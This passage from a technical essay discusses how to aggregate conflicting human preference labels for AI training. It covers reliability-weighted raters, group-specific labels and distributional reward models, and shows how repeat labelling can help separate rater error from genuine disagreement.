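This reply keeps the mathematics valid but does not change how the minority is treated. A rater who sides with the majority half the time has an accuracy of 0.5 under this definition. The definition also does not account for the size of the majority, and neither do hard labels.

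Shapley and Grofman add that they don't intend their models for cases where people's preferences differ so much that they could never agree on the criteria. But they think many apparent disagreements about goals are really about consequences. Two raters who disagree about a blunt response may both want the user to follow the advice, and differ only about which tone would make that more likely. This question has a correct answer, though finding it would take a study of users.

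Huang and colleagues, whose training method weights raters by estimated reliability, offer a different defence. They assume that each comparison has a "latent true preference", but they say this is a statistical estimate that combines conflicting labels and isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer.

A developer needs some summary of the votes, but that need doesn't justify giving some votes more weight than others. Huang and colleagues justify unequal weights by saying that some raters are more accurate while others are noisy or adversarial, but judging raters this way requires a standard outside the votes. Without one, the vote share is the more natural summary. In the minority example, 74% of votes on a style comparison would favour the majority's choice, while the Dawid-Skene estimate would be close to 100%.

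### Keeping the disagreement

In Ivey and colleagues' model, each comparison has one answer per group, so there is no need to choose between the groups. A rater's accuracy is then how often they match their own group's answer, so minority raters in the example would have an accuracy of 0.9, and log-odds weights would work within each group.

The developer has to know each rater's group and collect enough labels from every group. With four labels per comparison, as in MultiPref, 41% of comparisons would have no rater from a group that makes up 20% of the pool. The model also assumes that everyone in a group has the same view. When Ivey and colleagues grouped real raters by age, gender, race and education, their labels improved predictions of how each group would judge politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. They suggest that views on offensiveness did not line up with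 these groups.

Other methods model the spread of preferences directly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes one that gives each response a distribution of scores. This can distinguish a response that half of people love and half hate from one that everybody finds mediocre, even if their average scores are equal. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed split. If 80% of people prefer A, the system could follow a model that favours A 80% of the time and one that favours B otherwise. Strong optimization against a single reward model would tend to produce A nearly every time.

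Someone still has to decide what the system should do when raters disagree. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three aims: presenting the range of reasonable views in one response, adapting to a particular perspective, and varying responses to match how common each view is in the population. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that developers should first set an objective minimum standard, even though this would exclude many preferences people have. Raters could then be right or wrong about whether a response meets the standard, but their votes could not justify the standard itself.

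### Telling error from disagreement

Asking the same person again can help to separate error from disagreement. Suppose a share $m$ of people have a settled preference for A and the rest for B, and each answer has a probability $e$ of differing from the rater's settled preference. Let $w$ be the probability that one rater gives the same answer twice, and $b$ the probability that two different raters agree. Then

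$$2w-1=(1-2e)^2, \qquad 2b-1=(1-2e)^2(2m-1)^2.$$

The table shows three explanations for raters who agree with each other 60% of the time.

| Same rater repeats the answer | Error rate | Split in settled preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 100 to 0 |
| 80% | 11% | 79 to 21 |
| 100% | 0% | 72 to 28 |

In the top row, everyone wants the same response, and more labels or better weights would help find it. In the bottom row, nobody has made a mistake, so weights have no errors to correct.

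Researchers seldom report how often raters repeat their own answers. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, found only 56 papers that did among more than 80,000 in computational linguistics. In their experiment, 16 people labelled the same items twice, two weeks apart. When judging whether texts were offensive, they repeated their own answers 74.4% of the time and agreed with each other 68.3% of the time. If they had all held the same views but been just as inconsistent, they would still have disagreed on 25.6% of judgments, so inconsistency could explain about four fifths of the 31.7% disagreement. This task used only 50 texts, all chosen because earlier raters had disagreed about them.

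Abercrombie and colleagues also tested whether the two kinds of agreement could identify subjective items. Two researchers labelled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but these labels did not match the pattern of agreement. The researchers often disagreed with each other, so the test may have failed because their labels were unreliable.

A developer can check for order effects at the same time by swapping the two responses before the second judgment. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this for ratings of how similar two responses were. Raters gave the same overall score in 16 of 24 cases, and in the rest their scores changed by at most one point on a five-point scale.

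Repeat labels can't show whether a rater's consistent choice reflects a preference or a mistake. A rater who believes the wrong dose is right will choose it both times. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can be perfectly consistent while answering a different question from one who takes it to mean "supportive". *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) separates raters' failures to follow instructions from unclear instructions, insufficient information and differences in values, because each needs a different remedy. A developer could show raters a reliable source for the dose, or define "helpful" more precisely, and then ask again. Raters who change their answers probably lacked information or had understood the question differently. If they understand the question, accept the facts and still disagree, they probably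 want different things.
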